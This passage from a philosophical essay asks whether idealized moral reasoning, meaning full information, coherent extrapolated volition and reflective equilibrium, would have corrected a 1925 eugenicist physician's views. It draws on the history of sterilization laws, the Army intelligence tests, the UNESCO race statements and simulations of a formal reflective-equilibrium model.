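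Penrose's survey of patients at Colchester, published in the same year, found many different causes, some hereditary and some environmental. The present view of ordinary differences in intelligence is even further from the physician's. Undark's *An Unflinching Critique of the Eugenics Movement* (2022), a review of a book by the geneticist Adam Rutherford, gives his summary that hundreds of genes interact and account for only about half of the variation within a population. On a standard model of such traits, with random mating, sterilizing the lowest 1 percent would reduce the number of such people in the next generation by 6 or 7 percent, well below Fisher's figure.

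The physician also believes that the feeble-minded are outbreeding everyone else. Britain's count of mental defectives seemed to confirm this, since it had doubled between 1906 and 1927, but it depended on who came to the authorities' attention. Haldane suspected that unemployment explained much of the increase, because people who had managed in simple jobs could no longer find them. He added that the most severely disabled had few children and that eugenicists exaggerated the fertility of the rest.

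A condition can be entirely genetic and still respond to treatment. The physician misses this less obvious point when he thinks that immigrants' "inferior heredity" is beyond the help of schooling, and he probably makes the same mistake about the feeble-minded. Haldane's example was extreme short sight, which is often strongly hereditary and would have counted as partial blindness before spectacles. Phenylketonuria is a better example, because it causes severe intellectual disability through a recessive gene, much as Goddard imagined. Since the 1950s doctors have prevented most of the damage with a special diet started in infancy. An AI advising the physician could tell him about the diet, which would help his patients more than several centuries of sterilization would.

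These corrections would make it very hard for him to apply a law like Virginia's honestly, because it required the board to find that an inmate would probably have inadequate children through heredity. If about one in fourteen children of such parents is defective, as in Birmingham, that finding is false for almost every inmate, though it might still be true of a few with rare conditions. A scrupulous board member would have to stop signing most petitions, whatever he thought of bodily liberty.

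He could, however, ask the legislature for a different law. Many people argued that the feeble-minded would be bad parents or would burden the taxpayer, and neither argument depends on genetics. Sterilization programmes in the United States and Canada continued after the Second World War, by which time the old theory had lost most of its scientific support.

### Three experts who changed their minds

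We can't give a man of 1925 full information and see what happens, so the closest substitute is the recorded reasons of experts who had supported eugenics and later turned against some part of it. These experts are a small and unrepresentative sample, and some were responding to the Depression and the rise of Nazism as well as to the evidence.

Goddard went furthest in revising the factual claims. He had invented the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of about 8 to 12. The Canadian Eugenics Archive points out that this category was so vague that diagnosticians could fit almost anyone they liked into it. In a 1928 paper, *Feeblemindedness: A Question of Definition*, Goddard joked that he had gone over to the enemy and said that morons were not incurable and did not generally need to live in institutions. He thought the right education would enable them to manage their own affairs, and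 that the danger of their having more severely disabled children was probably negligible.

Goddard had mainly changed his factual beliefs about what training could achieve and what parents passed on. This removed his case for controlling the reproduction of people he classed as morons, so better information worked much as defenders of idealization would hope. But he seems to have kept judging people by whether they could support themselves and behave properly. He had once thought morons could not, and now he thought they could. Someone who still could not after good schooling would have gained nothing from his change of mind. He was also still defending his old Kallikak study in 1942.

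Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University, had promoted eugenics before the First World War but later objected to its scientific method. *The Biology of Superiority*, which he published in the widely read magazine *The American Mercury* in 1927, argued that eugenicists still assumed that like simply produced like, which genetics had shown to be false. Pearl tested the assumption by looking up the families of famous people, and found that most had undistinguished parents and children. He also accused eugenicists of presenting class and race prejudice as science. Newspapers across the country reported his attack.

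But Pearl's remedy was to reform eugenics, and someone who wants better methods can still want a better-bred population. Higher standards of evidence made him reject bad arguments for his views, but not always the views themselves. His private letters from the 1920s show that he was still prejudiced and favoured limits on the number of Jewish students at universities.

Of the three, Hermann Muller broke most dramatically with the American movement but changed his aims the least. He was a socialist and one of the great geneticists of the century, known for showing in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations. At a eugenics congress in New York in 1932, he argued that nobody could compare the heredity of rich and poor while their children grew up in such different conditions. A conservative could accept this point about method, but Muller drew the socialist conclusion that society had to become more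 equal before eugenics could work.

In 1939 Muller was the main author of the Geneticists' Manifesto, which some twenty other scientists signed, including Haldane and Huxley. It answered a journalist's question about how to improve the world's population genetically. The signatories wanted economic security for parents, an end to race prejudice, and wide access to birth control, including voluntary sterilization. They also called for conscious selection for health, intelligence and a cooperative temperament, and looked forward to a time when everyone would be born with what people then called genius. Muller later promoted sperm banks stocked by outstanding men.

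The manifesto is strong evidence that people can understand genetics well and still support the eugenic aim, because its signatories knew as much about heredity as anyone alive. It dropped compulsion and class bias, the worst features of the movement, mainly because of political values that many of the signatories already held. Fisher, a conservative, had comparable technical knowledge but never moved in their direction. In a 1948 reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had worked with the Nazi regime, he wrote that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German stock by eliminating "manifest defectives". He also continued to believe in inborn mental differences between races.

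### Whether the aim survives

Correct genetics may undermine the aim of improving heredity, as well as particular policies and the promise of quick results. Penrose argued that no group of experts could decide which traits were desirable, because a trait that does harm in one environment may help in another. Haldane compared the poor to Jersey cows on the African veldt. The breed gives excellent milk in an English meadow, but on the veldt it does worse than the local scrub cattle and may die. If nobody can rank inherited traits without specifying an environment, then "improving the stock" has no clear meaning, and a fully informed physician could not want it in the form he does now.

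This argument works against general rankings of people, but it is much weaker against a fatal childhood disease, which is bad in any environment. The aim would therefore narrow to preventing such diseases, and most people today would accept a version of that, such as offering genetic tests to couples who want them. Full information would also include the technology for those tests. In 1934 Haldane expected that better maps of human chromosomes would let doctors identify carriers, and he thought a few thousand pounds would pay for a useful start. He underestimated the price, but he was right that more knowledge would make selection more effective. An AI that told the physician everything would give him both the case against the Virginia programme and the means to run a more accurate one.

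But this reading of "the facts" is perhaps too narrow. Full information includes what happens to sterilized people as well as genetics. The physician believes that the operation is safe and nearly painless. According to Haldane, it was about as dangerous for men as having a tooth out, but for women it was comparable to an operation for appendicitis, and he expected somewhat under 1 percent of them to die. A full account would also describe how women felt when they learned, sometimes years later, why they could not have children.

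It would also describe the misdiagnoses. Frederick Trouton could not read until he was twelve, and Haldane remarked that an ordinary elementary school would have sent him to a class for defectives. At seventeen he discovered the law in physical chemistry that bears his name. John Hill, a farm labourer in Washington State, stole some hams to feed his five children. The judge thought the whole family mentally subnormal. He suspended a prison sentence of up to fifteen years and suggested a vasectomy, and Hill agreed. Haldane noted that it had not occurred to the judge that the children might be dull because they were starving. Carrie Buck, whom Virginia sterilized after winning *Buck v. Bell*, had done normal work at school. Her daughter, whom a witness had judged backward as a baby, later made the honour roll.

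Facts like these would surely influence the physician more than a formula. He is considerate to his patients, and he approves of sterilization partly because he believes that it does them little harm and that the boards choose the right people. If he lost both beliefs, he might well oppose the Virginia act altogether. This is the best case for full information as a moral corrective, because the facts he has to consider include the people being sterilized.

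The case has a limit, since misdiagnosis is an objection only to sterilizing the wrong people. In the online discussion of Buchanan's paper on eugenics, Kershnar defends sterilizing people with severe cognitive disabilities, arguing that they cannot validly consent to pregnancy and would be incompetent parents. He says that Carrie Buck's case is irrelevant if she was not disabled. He also cites a significant risk of disabled children, but admits that he does not know whether the risk exists. Another commenter replies that doctors should not damage a healthy body to prevent the birth of a child who may be healthy and whom relatives could help to raise. Kershnar answers that bodily integrity has no value in itself. Neither of them has made an error about heredity that the other could correct, and the physician of 1925 could know all of genetics and still agree with Kershnar.

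## Correcting the facts about race

The physician of 1925 had evidence that looked excellent for ranking northern Europeans above other people. During the First World War, US Army psychologists had given intelligence tests to well over a million recruits, and one of the psychologists had recently published a book that drew conclusions about race from the scores.

### The Army tests

Recruits who could read English took a group test called alpha. The others took beta, which consisted of mazes, picture puzzles and similar tasks that examiners explained in pantomime. Men who did badly on alpha were supposed to take beta, and those who did badly on beta were supposed to be examined individually, but the examiners were often too rushed to recall everyone.

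Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army's tests, put a large sample of the results on a single scale that ran to about 25. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (Brigham, 1923), he reported an average of 13.77 for some 81,000 native-born white recruits, 12.05 for 12,000 foreign-born white recruits and 10.41 for 23,000 Black recruits. He then estimated how much "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" blood each European country had, and concluded that the Nordics were the most intelligent. Here he relied partly on Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race*, a popular book on Nordic superiority, and he apologized for being a novice in anthropology. He wanted selective immigration and an end to the "propagation of defective strains". Robert Yerkes, who had directed the Army's testing, recommended the book to lawmakers in a foreword, saying it offered "not theories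 or opinions but facts".

The best argument against Brigham was in his own tables, which showed that immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored higher, and that after twenty years they scored the same as the native-born.

| Years in the United States | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 11.41 |
| 6 to 10 | 11.74 |
| 11 to 15 | 12.47 |
| 16 to 20 | 13.55 |
| Over 20 | 13.82 |
| Native-born white recruits | 13.77 |

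The obvious explanation is that the tests partly measured familiarity with American life. Brigham considered this and rejected it. He argued that if English and schooling explained the rise, it should appear in the alpha scores but not in the beta scores, since beta required no English. Both rose by about 1.1 points. He inferred that the earlier immigrants had been more intelligent from birth, and that the country was admitting worse and worse people.

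The inference holds only if beta measured nothing that a newcomer had to learn. But one part of beta asked men to draw what was missing from a picture, such as the net on a tennis court or the horn on a phonograph. A farm worker from Sicily might never have seen either. Brigham's answer to the general worry was that if the tests did involve something typically American, "we are indeed fortunate, for this is America". That answer might be a reason to prefer immigrants who adapt quickly, but in giving it Brigham conceded that the scores may not measure inborn ability.

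Several people pointed out the problem at the time. In *Brains and the immigrant*, an article for *The Nation*, the anthropologist Herskovits observed that the highest-scoring nationalities came from countries with good schools, and that the English-speaking countries scored highest of all. JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters* reported that Franz Boas, the leading American anthropologist, disputed Brigham's claim that the heredity of Italian immigrants had declined within twenty years. Horace Mann Bond, a Black educator who reviewed the book in 1924, warned that the tests had become material for propaganda. Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions* quotes his advice that every Black student should learn in detail how the tests worked.

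The comparison of Black and white recruits had the same weakness. More than half of the Black recruits from the South had not gone beyond the third grade. Northern Black recruits had more schooling and scored higher, and those from Ohio and Illinois had higher median alpha scores than white recruits from Mississippi and Arkansas. Brigham accepted that schooling had some effect, but he also attributed the northern Black recruits' higher scores to white ancestry and suggested that the more intelligent had moved north. He called it "misleading and unsound" to insist on comparing groups with equal education. He argued that a race's schools were part of its heritage, so matching children by education would select either superior Black children or inferior white ones. He could therefore dismiss any equal result as a bad sample, which made his conclusion almost impossible to refute.

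In 1930 Brigham withdrew the whole analysis in *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups*. He now held that psychologists could not add up scores from such different tests as if they measured one thing, or use a test in English to compare people who had not had the same chance to learn English. He wrote that his own study had been "without foundation". Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a survey of race relations, records that Brigham had repudiated his own book. But the retraction came six years after the Immigration Act, and Congress kept quotas by national origin until 1965.

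Brigham's retraction is encouraging for anyone who hopes that facts can correct moral errors, since a committed expert gave up a racial ranking for technical reasons. But he had shown only that the tests could not compare races. Someone who already believed in a racial hierarchy could accept this and still expect better tests to confirm it.

### Immigrants' children and migrants from the South

A more direct test of the physician's beliefs is whether the supposedly fixed traits change when people move to a new environment. Boas had tested this with head shape, which anthropologists used to classify races because they thought it was stable. For the US Immigration Commission, he and his assistants measured nearly 18,000 immigrants and children of immigrants in New York, and he published the results between 1910 and 1912. The main measure was head width as a percentage of head length. East European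 Jews had rounder heads than Sicilians, but the American-born children of the two groups were more alike. The averages shifted by up to about two percentage points.

The size of this effect is still in dispute. *A reassessment of human cranial plasticity* (Sparks and Jantz, 2002) reanalysed the data and argued that Boas was wrong, because the effect of the American environment was tiny compared with the differences between ethnic groups. *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form* (Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard, 2003) used the same data and confirmed his main conclusion that head shape responds to the environment. Their second article, *Boas's changes in bodily form*, suggested that the two teams had asked different questions. The findings are compatible if head shape changes a little but remains mostly inherited. That would refute the claim that racial types never change, but the physician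 could not infer anything about intelligence from it.

The Columbia psychologist Otto Klineberg studied intelligence itself. In *An Experimental Study of Speed* (1928), he reviewed attempts to compare races under equal conditions and concluded that nobody had yet done so strictly. In *Negro Intelligence and Selective Migration* (1935), he tested Brigham's suggestion that the more intelligent Black southerners had gone north. He looked up the school records of children who had left several southern cities and found that their marks had been about average. He and his students also tested some 3,000 Black children in New York. In one of these studies, the average IQ was about 81 among children who had lived in the city for less than a year, and about 87 among those who had lived there for more than four years or were born there.

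Klineberg compared different children, so the earlier arrivals might have been a better group to begin with, as Brigham had said of immigrants. The sociologist Everett Lee tested this objection in 1951 by following the same children through school in Philadelphia. Those who had come from the South before first grade gained about six points by ninth grade. A gap between Black and white averages remained, but it was no evidence of a difference in heredity, because even in the North Black children did not have the same schools, housing or incomes as white children.

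### What changed scientists' minds

In *Geneticists and the Biology of Race Crossing*, the historian William Provine (1973) examined why geneticists changed their views on race crossing, the period's term for having children with someone of another race. He found that their published opinions reversed in two steps between 1930 and 1950. In the 1930s they stopped condemning crosses between very different races and said the effects were unknown. During and soon after the Second World War, they began to say such crosses were biologically harmless. They reversed their position with little new data on people of mixed ancestry.

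The first step had more evidence behind it than the second. Charles Davenport, a prominent American eugenicist, had argued that mixed-race children would inherit physical and mental traits that did not fit together. His own study in Jamaica, published in 1929, gave the idea so little support that he called it a hypothesis, and research in Hawaii and on Pitcairn Island did not support it. But this lack of evidence for harm did not prove that race mixing was harmless. The major study of mixed-race births in Hawaii, which found no significant effect on birth weight, malformations or infant deaths, appeared in 1967, after geneticists had made up their minds.

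Geneticists' belief in inborn mental differences between races lasted longer. *Geneticists and Race* (Provine, 1986) gives the example of William Castle of Harvard. In 1930 he accused Davenport's side of looking for evidence of what they already liked to think, but in 1924 he had himself written that white people had "less skin pigment and more intelligence". From about 1925 some geneticists described the evidence as inconclusive, but most assumed that proof of the differences would eventually turn up. By 1939, aware of Nazi racial policy, most of those who still held the belief had stopped publishing it. A. Franklin Shull called Black people mentally inferior in the 1926 and 1938 editions of his textbook. In 1947 he dismissed rankings of races as rationalizations by people who profited from them, though he still thought that races "unquestionably" differed in their mental gifts.

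Nazism therefore seems to have changed what geneticists published more than what they believed. It also did not start the retreat from scientific racism. *The Retreat of Scientific Racism* (Barkan 1993) dates the refutation of racial science to the years between the wars and gives much of the credit to outsiders who had entered mainstream science: women, Jews and leftists. They had reasons to examine claims that their colleagues took for granted. A *Library Journal* review, reprinted by Powell's, summarizes the book as arguing that politics and society mattered as much as new scientific understanding. *Race-mixing and science in the United States* (Farber 2003) argues that historians have undervalued the science, particularly Boas's anthropology and Theodosius Dobzhansky's evolutionary biology, which supplied arguments against racism. Both could be right, since politics may affect who looks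 for errors in a theory, and those people still need evidence to find them.

This history makes it doubtful that scientists gave up belief in racial hierarchy simply because they learned the facts. But an idealized physician would receive the facts whether or not anyone had a motive to look for them. His conclusion would depend on which facts he received, and Brandt's procedure would give him only the science of his day. In Provine's judgment, anyone who read the geneticists in 1924 could only have concluded that there were hereditary differences in intelligence between races, and this was good science at the time. At most, a very careful advisor might have used Brigham's table to persuade the physician that such differences were "not proven".

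Coherent extrapolated volition would give the physician everything learned since, including a point about heredity that Brigham missed. Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, explained it in 1970 with an example. If someone sows one handful of seed from a mixed bag in rich soil and another from the same bag in poor soil, heredity explains why some plants within each plot are taller than others, but the difference between the plots comes entirely from the soil. A trait can therefore be strongly hereditary within two groups even though heredity has nothing to do with the difference between them. The physician would also learn that Brigham's main prediction failed. Brigham expected American intelligence to decline at an accelerating rate as the races mixed, but average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the century, far too fast for a change in heredity to be the cause.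 This evidence removes the physician's grounds for his ranking, though it doesn't prove that every group has exactly the same average inherited ability.

### The UNESCO statements

After the Second World War, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was instructed to spread scientific facts that would remove racial prejudice. In December 1949 it convened a panel in Paris, made up mostly of sociologists. Duedahl recounts in *From Racial Strangers to Ethnic Minorities* that the anthropologist Ashley Montagu wrote most of the panel's draft overnight in a hotel. Montagu hoped that discrediting the concept of race would stop anyone from using racial theories for political purposes.

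The statement appeared in July 1950. The panel called race a social myth for all practical purposes and held that all groups had much the same range of mental capacities. It added that human beings are born with drives towards cooperation. Many geneticists and physical anthropologists shared its aim but objected to its science. They thought races had some biological reality and that nobody had proved mental equality, and they particularly disliked the sentence about cooperation.

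UNESCO therefore asked twelve physical anthropologists and geneticists to write a second statement in June 1951. They wrote that available knowledge gave no basis for believing that human groups differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development. They also found no evidence that race mixture did biological harm. UNESCO sent the text to 106 specialists, of whom 80 replied. By Provine's count, 23 accepted it entirely, 26 accepted its general tenor but not every detail, and the rest disagreed strongly. UNESCO's *The Race Concept* (1952) printed many of the replies alongside the statement.

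R. A. Fisher, who had defended sterilization against Punnett's arithmetic, rejected the statement's central claim. He wanted it to say that science gave a firm basis for believing in innate mental differences, reasoning that the groups undoubtedly differed in a very large number of genes. This argument is weak because two groups can differ in many genes without differing in the ones that affect the mind, and any differences in those genes could cancel out. But Fisher did not go on to defend racial domination. He said that the practical problem was to share the planet's resources "amicably with persons of materially different nature", and that well-meant denials of the differences were obscuring this problem.

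Hermann Muller agreed with Fisher that some average mental differences between races probably existed, but he thought they were small compared with the effects of upbringing and the variation within each race. He wanted equal opportunities and equal civil rights for everyone, and he thought it dangerous to base the case for fair treatment on identical genes. Muller and Fisher were among the best geneticists in the world and had the same evidence. Because they still disagreed about the facts in 1951, six years after the defeat of Nazi Germany, it was risky to make equal rights depend on settling them.

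### Equal ability and equal rights

The second statement addresses this risk in its eighth point, which says that equality of opportunity and equality in law "in no way depend" on people being equal in endowment. The statement therefore makes two separate claims, that human groups do not differ by nature in ability and that unequal ability would not justify unequal rights. Evidence about intelligence bears only on the first. The geneticist Walter Landauer complained to UNESCO that the statement blurred this distinction. He said that finding an unequal distribution of genes for mental traits would not change his ethics.

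People had accepted the second claim without the first long before 1951. In 1865 the English biologist T. H. Huxley argued that Black people and white women should have the same opportunities as white men, although he was sure that white men would come out ahead. Our duty, he wrote, was to see "that injustice is not added to inequality". Edward East, a Harvard geneticist of the 1920s, condemned discrimination on trains and in restaurants. But he also called it a plain fact that Black people were mentally inferior, and wanted a permanent gulf between the races to prevent mixed marriages. His belief in civil rights only partly limited the conclusions he drew from his racial science.

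New facts can also correct the first claim without establishing the second. The physician reasons that some races have less ability, that people with less ability count for somewhat less, and that those races therefore count for less. New facts remove the first premise and block the conclusion, but the second premise still applies to individuals. The sociologist Frank Hankins reasoned similarly in *The Racial Basis of Civilization* (1926), an attack on the Nordic doctrine. He argued that gifted Italians, Jews, Turks, Chinese and Black people would make better citizens than average Nordics, and that on biological grounds alone the country should admit anyone of any race who was free of "hereditary taint" and scored above average on an intelligence test. A physician who thought like this would have no reason to support the 1924 quotas, but he could keep signing sterilization orders.

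Hankins also acknowledged popular racial antipathy as a non-biological objection to his policy. The German anthropologist Hans Weinert raised a similar point in his reply to UNESCO. He remarked that people rank races whether or not biology justifies it, and defended bans on mixed marriage by asking which of the signatories would let his daughter marry an Aboriginal Australian. Correcting someone's beliefs about intelligence does not remove a simple preference for his own race.

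The Genetics Society of America faced the same problem in the 1970s. The first draft of its resolution on race and intelligence stressed that there was no convincing evidence of a genetic difference between races. Norman Horowitz, a member, objected that this disputed the racists' premise but not their logic, so the case for equality would fail if someone later proved the premise. The final version left the factual question open and based its rejection of discrimination on respect for each individual. In 1976, 94 percent of the 1,488 members who responded supported it.

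Horowitz was right about the logic, but there is a psychological argument for idealization. One reader of Buchanan's case study suggested that people discount the rights of others only because of what experts have told them. If so, people who abandoned the factual claim would abandon the hierarchy too. It would also be odd for campaigners to work so hard at proving inferiority if nobody's opinion depended on it. According to *From Wikipedia* (2014), a blog post that reproduces an encyclopedia entry, the eugenicist Harry Laughlin used Brigham's book to great effect in the congressional debates of 1924.

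That last example may be weaker than it looks. In 1983, Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the record of the debates and found that intelligence tests had played very little part in them. People may also collect evidence for a view that they would keep without it. Henry Garrett, a past president of the American Psychological Association, had every opportunity to learn what was wrong with the old tests. Winston, a historian of psychology, describes how Garrett went on defending racial theory and segregation after the Second World War. White Americans' views on Black people's intelligence and on segregation both changed after 1940, but much else changed too, so it is hard to say how far one change caused the other.

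Unlike Garrett, the physician has not built a career on his ranking of races, so full information would probably lead him to abandon the ranking. His view that "lower" races count for less would then apply to nobody, and he might accept Italian and Jewish immigrants as readily as Danes. But he could still defend the quotas by arguing that a nation may put the preservation of its own stock first.

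## Making moral judgments consistent

No fact about intelligence can refute the physician's claim that a nation may put the preservation of its own stock first. But one of his other moral judgments might contradict it, and then he would have to give up one of the two. The main task of reflective equilibrium is to remove such contradictions, which requires no new information, so someone could have done it in 1925.

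Making the physician's moral judgments consistent may not have helped much. If two judgments contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but he can't tell which from the contradiction alone. He would probably keep the one he felt surer of, and in 1925 that could easily have been the worse one.

### The objection from poor inputs

Philosophers call this worry "garbage in, garbage out". In *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, Ellis and McBrayer (2019) describe it as the complaint that the method has no principled reason to rely on some inputs rather than others. Peter Singer raised a version of it in 1974. He suspected that many of our moral judgments come from religions we have since discarded, or from customs that once helped a group survive, and he saw no reason for a moral theory to have to fit them. The physician's wish to preserve the national stock looks like a good example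 of such a custom.

Richard Brandt argued more generally in 1979 that the coherence of someone's beliefs is a reason to accept them only if some of them were credible to begin with, since a novelist can also write a coherent story. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagined a person who sincerely judges that people must occasionally kill at random. He could follow the method without making a mistake and still hold this view. Kelly and McGrath concluded that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding. This is sensible advice, but it would not have helped the physician much, because his judgments about heredity and the public good were justified by the standards of his profession.

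Defenders of the method reply that there is nothing better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one who calls it "the only defensible method", and a critic who rejects one judgment does have to rely on another. Defenders add that the background theories in wide reflective equilibrium can discredit a starting judgment by explaining where it came from. Suppose the physician learns that Virginia first banned interracial marriage while it was building a slave society. He might then wonder whether his horror of such marriages is moral insight or only a habit that suited slaveholders.

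This reply works in principle, but it depends on which theories are available. In 1925 the obvious background theories for a doctor to consult were eugenics and racial psychology. A doctor who conscientiously widened his reflection would have read Goddard on feeble-mindedness and Brigham on the Army tests, and ended up with more support for his errors than he started with.

### What Rawls put in at the start

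Rawls's own use of the method shows how much its results depend on the inputs. The injustice of racial discrimination was one of his fixed points, so he expected any acceptable theory of justice to agree with it. His own theory does, because people choose its principles as if they did not know their place in society, and someone who doesn't know his race has no motive to favour it. But Rawls said he would adjust both the terms of this imaginary choice and his particular judgments until the resulting principles matched the judgments. Since he started from the judgment that racial discrimination is unjust, his theory's agreement with it is no evidence that the method would have led him there if he had not already believed it.

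Rawls had no such fixed point about eugenics, and his position was closer to the views of the 1920s. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wrote that a society should at least preserve its general level of natural abilities over time and prevent serious defects from spreading, by measures that people would accept for the sake of their descendants. He did not propose compulsion, and the basic liberties in his theory would probably rule out a law like Virginia's. Still, a morally serious American philosopher reached this conclusion more than forty years after *Buck v. Bell*.

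### From vaccination to sterilization

Judges have to make their decisions consistent with earlier ones, so court cases are a public record of this kind of reasoning. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Virginia in Carrie Buck's case, and Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. wrote the opinion. The Court had ruled in 1905 that Massachusetts could require vaccination during a smallpox outbreak and fine a man five dollars for refusing. Holmes held that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". He also argued that since the nation sometimes called on its best citizens to die in war, it should be able to demand a smaller sacrifice from people who were already a burden. Holmes had risked his own life in the Civil War, where he was wounded three times.

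Holmes was doing ordinary moral reasoning when he took a judgment that most people accepted then and still accept, found a principle behind it and applied that principle to a new case. But his principle was broader than the vaccination case required. Vaccination protects people from an immediate danger and leaves the vaccinated person able to have children, and the man in Massachusetts only had to pay a fine. A narrower principle that included these facts would have explained the earlier ruling just as well without applying to Carrie Buck. Someone who finds forced sterilization abhorrent will take Holmes's inference as proof that his principle was too broad, but Holmes had no reason to look for a narrower one because he did not find sterilization abhorrent.

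Buck's lawyer had also accused Virginia of inconsistency, because the law applied to the inmates of institutions but not to similar people outside. Holmes answered that sterilized inmates could go home and make room for others, so the state would come closer to equal treatment by sterilizing more people.

A similar complaint succeeded fifteen years later. An Oklahoma law allowed the state to sterilize people convicted three times of certain felonies, which included theft but not embezzlement. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) the Court unanimously struck the law down, mainly because it treated a chicken thief and an embezzler differently for much the same wrong. Consistency alone did not require this result, since Oklahoma could have met the objection by sterilizing embezzlers too. The justices had added a moral premise, that having children is a basic civil right, and this made them much stricter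 about unequal treatment. They did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*, and Virginia continued to sterilize inmates for another thirty years.

### Consistency and race

Consistency had a better chance of correcting views on race, because Americans already professed a principle that their own conduct violated. Gunnar Myrdal built *An American Dilemma* around the conflict between white Americans' belief in liberty and equal opportunity for everyone and their denial of both to Black Americans. He expected the general belief to prevail in the end. If the physician believes that all men are created equal, that belief gives him a reason to give up the view that some races count for less.

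But Myrdal saw another way to escape the contradiction. White Americans could keep their creed if they believed that Black people were naturally inferior and treated them as an exception. He thought a people so attached to equality especially needed this belief if they were unwilling to live up to their principles. The desire to be consistent may therefore have helped create false beliefs about race. Knowing the facts makes this escape much harder, so consistency would do more to correct the moral judgments of a fully informed physician than those of the actual one.

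Consistency would still do little about the immigration quotas. It requires the physician to grant other nations the right he claims for his own, so he has to accept that Italy or Japan may keep out Americans to preserve its own stock, and he can easily accept that. The British philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a more demanding test in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), which asks whether a Nazi would still want to exterminate the Jews if he discovered that he was one. Hare thought that most Nazis would change their minds, and he called the few who would accept their own deaths fanatics, whom this kind of argument could not persuade. The physician can pass this test on immigration without being a fanatic, because being refused entry to Japan would hardly affect him.

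### Four sentences with two endings

A contradiction is easier to find in the physician's views on sterilization. Suppose he agrees with the first two of the four sentences below in a board meeting, and with the last two when he is thinking of his own patients.

| | Sentence | Ending with sterilization | Ending without sterilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Doctors may override a person's refusal when the public would gain. | Accept | Reject |
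| **2** | Doctors may sterilize an inmate who refuses. | Accept | Reject |
| **3** | Doctors may never override a person's refusal. | Reject | Accept |
| **4** | Doctors may not operate on a private patient who refuses, even when the public would gain. | Reject | Accept |

The physician believes that the public gains when doctors sterilize inmates. Given this belief, sentence 1 implies sentence 2 and contradicts sentences 3 and 4. Sentence 3 implies sentence 4 and contradicts sentences 1 and 2. He can make his views consistent by keeping sentence 1, in which case he continues to support sterilization and has to admit that the public good could also justify operating on his private patients. Or he can keep sentence 3, resign from the board and oppose the Virginia act. Either way, he has one principle and keeps two of his original four judgments.

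In practice he would probably try to keep both sentence 2 and sentence 4, and he already has a way to do it. He thinks a refusal counts only if the person can judge well for himself, and he believes that his patients can and inmates can't. He could then drop sentences 1 and 3 as too crude, and a critic could only challenge how he applies the distinction. Carrie Buck could presumably judge for herself. A banker's son with the same diagnosis as an inmate could judge no better than the inmate, yet the physician has never proposed to sterilize him. This might embarrass the physician into changing his mind, but he could also follow Holmes and propose sterilizing the banker's son too.

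### A formula for reflective equilibrium

Three philosophers have turned this kind of adjustment into a procedure that a computer can run. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, describe a person's moral view as a set of judgments together with a theory, which is a set of principles. All of these come from a fixed pool of sentences with fixed logical relations between them. Every combination of judgments and theory gets a score:

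*Z* = *a*·*A* + *s*·*S* + *f*·*F*

*A* stands for account, or how closely the judgments match the theory's consequences. *S* stands for systematicity, which is high when a few principles have many consequences. *F* stands for faithfulness to the starting judgments. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1 and determine how much each term matters.

Each term equals 1 − *x*², where *x* measures what has gone wrong. For account, *x* is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences in the pool (a sentence and its negation count as one). The penalty is 1 point for each judgment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence that the person has not yet accepted. For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies. For faithfulness, *x* is the number of starting judgments that the person has dropped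 or reversed, divided by the number of sentences in the pool. New judgments carry no penalty here. Because *x* is squared, large misfits lower a term disproportionately more than small ones.

The computer first finds the theory with the highest score for the current judgments. Then it finds the judgments with the highest score for that theory, and it repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because the score never falls and the number of combinations of theory and judgments is finite. A result is a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the judgments are exactly what the theory implies.

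We can score the physician's four sentences by hand, using weights of 0.55 for account (*A*), 0.35 for systematicity (*S*) and 0.10 for faithfulness (*F*). If he builds on sentence 1, his judgments match his theory perfectly and he has only one principle, so *A* and *S* are both 1. He has reversed two of his four starting judgments, so *F* is 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75. The total is 0.55 + 0.35 + 0.075 = 0.975. The ending without sterilization also scores 0.975, and the computer breaks ties at random, so the physician's policy depends on chance. If he keeps sentences 2 and 4 as two separate principles, he scores slightly less, 0.953, because his theory is less systematic.

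Now suppose the physician also believes that during an epidemic doctors may vaccinate people who refuse. This follows from sentence 1 and contradicts sentence 3. The ending with sterilization now preserves three of his five starting judgments and scores 0.984, while the other ending preserves two and scores 0.964. A reasonable judgment about vaccination has moved the result towards sterilization, as it did for Holmes. If he added a sixth judgment, that doctors may not infect unwilling patients to study a disease, the scores would be equal again.

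The outcome can depend on how many examples of each kind come to mind, which is worrying. The model exaggerates this because it treats all judgments as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and note that the model could easily give firmer judgments more weight. The physician might then give up sterilization because he cares more about his patients than about the board's policy, but another man on the same board might not. Correct facts would also matter. If the physician learned that the public gains nothing from sterilizing inmates, sentence 1 would no longer support sentence 2. An AI following coherent extrapolated volition would not have to choose a side at random, since it would count the contradiction as muddle and give the physician's wish less weight.

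### What the simulations found

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, using two random starting points for each set and the same weights as in the example above. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77 percent) had only one result. In the others, the same starting judgments could lead to different equilibria, depending on how the computer broke ties.

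Different starting points led to the same result much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point had exactly one result, 648 (about 27 percent) had identical results. Freivogel considers this respectable for random inputs. He also used a looser test of whether two people could combine their judgments without contradiction. Only 7 percent of the pairs passed this test at the start, compared with 31 percent of the pairs of results.

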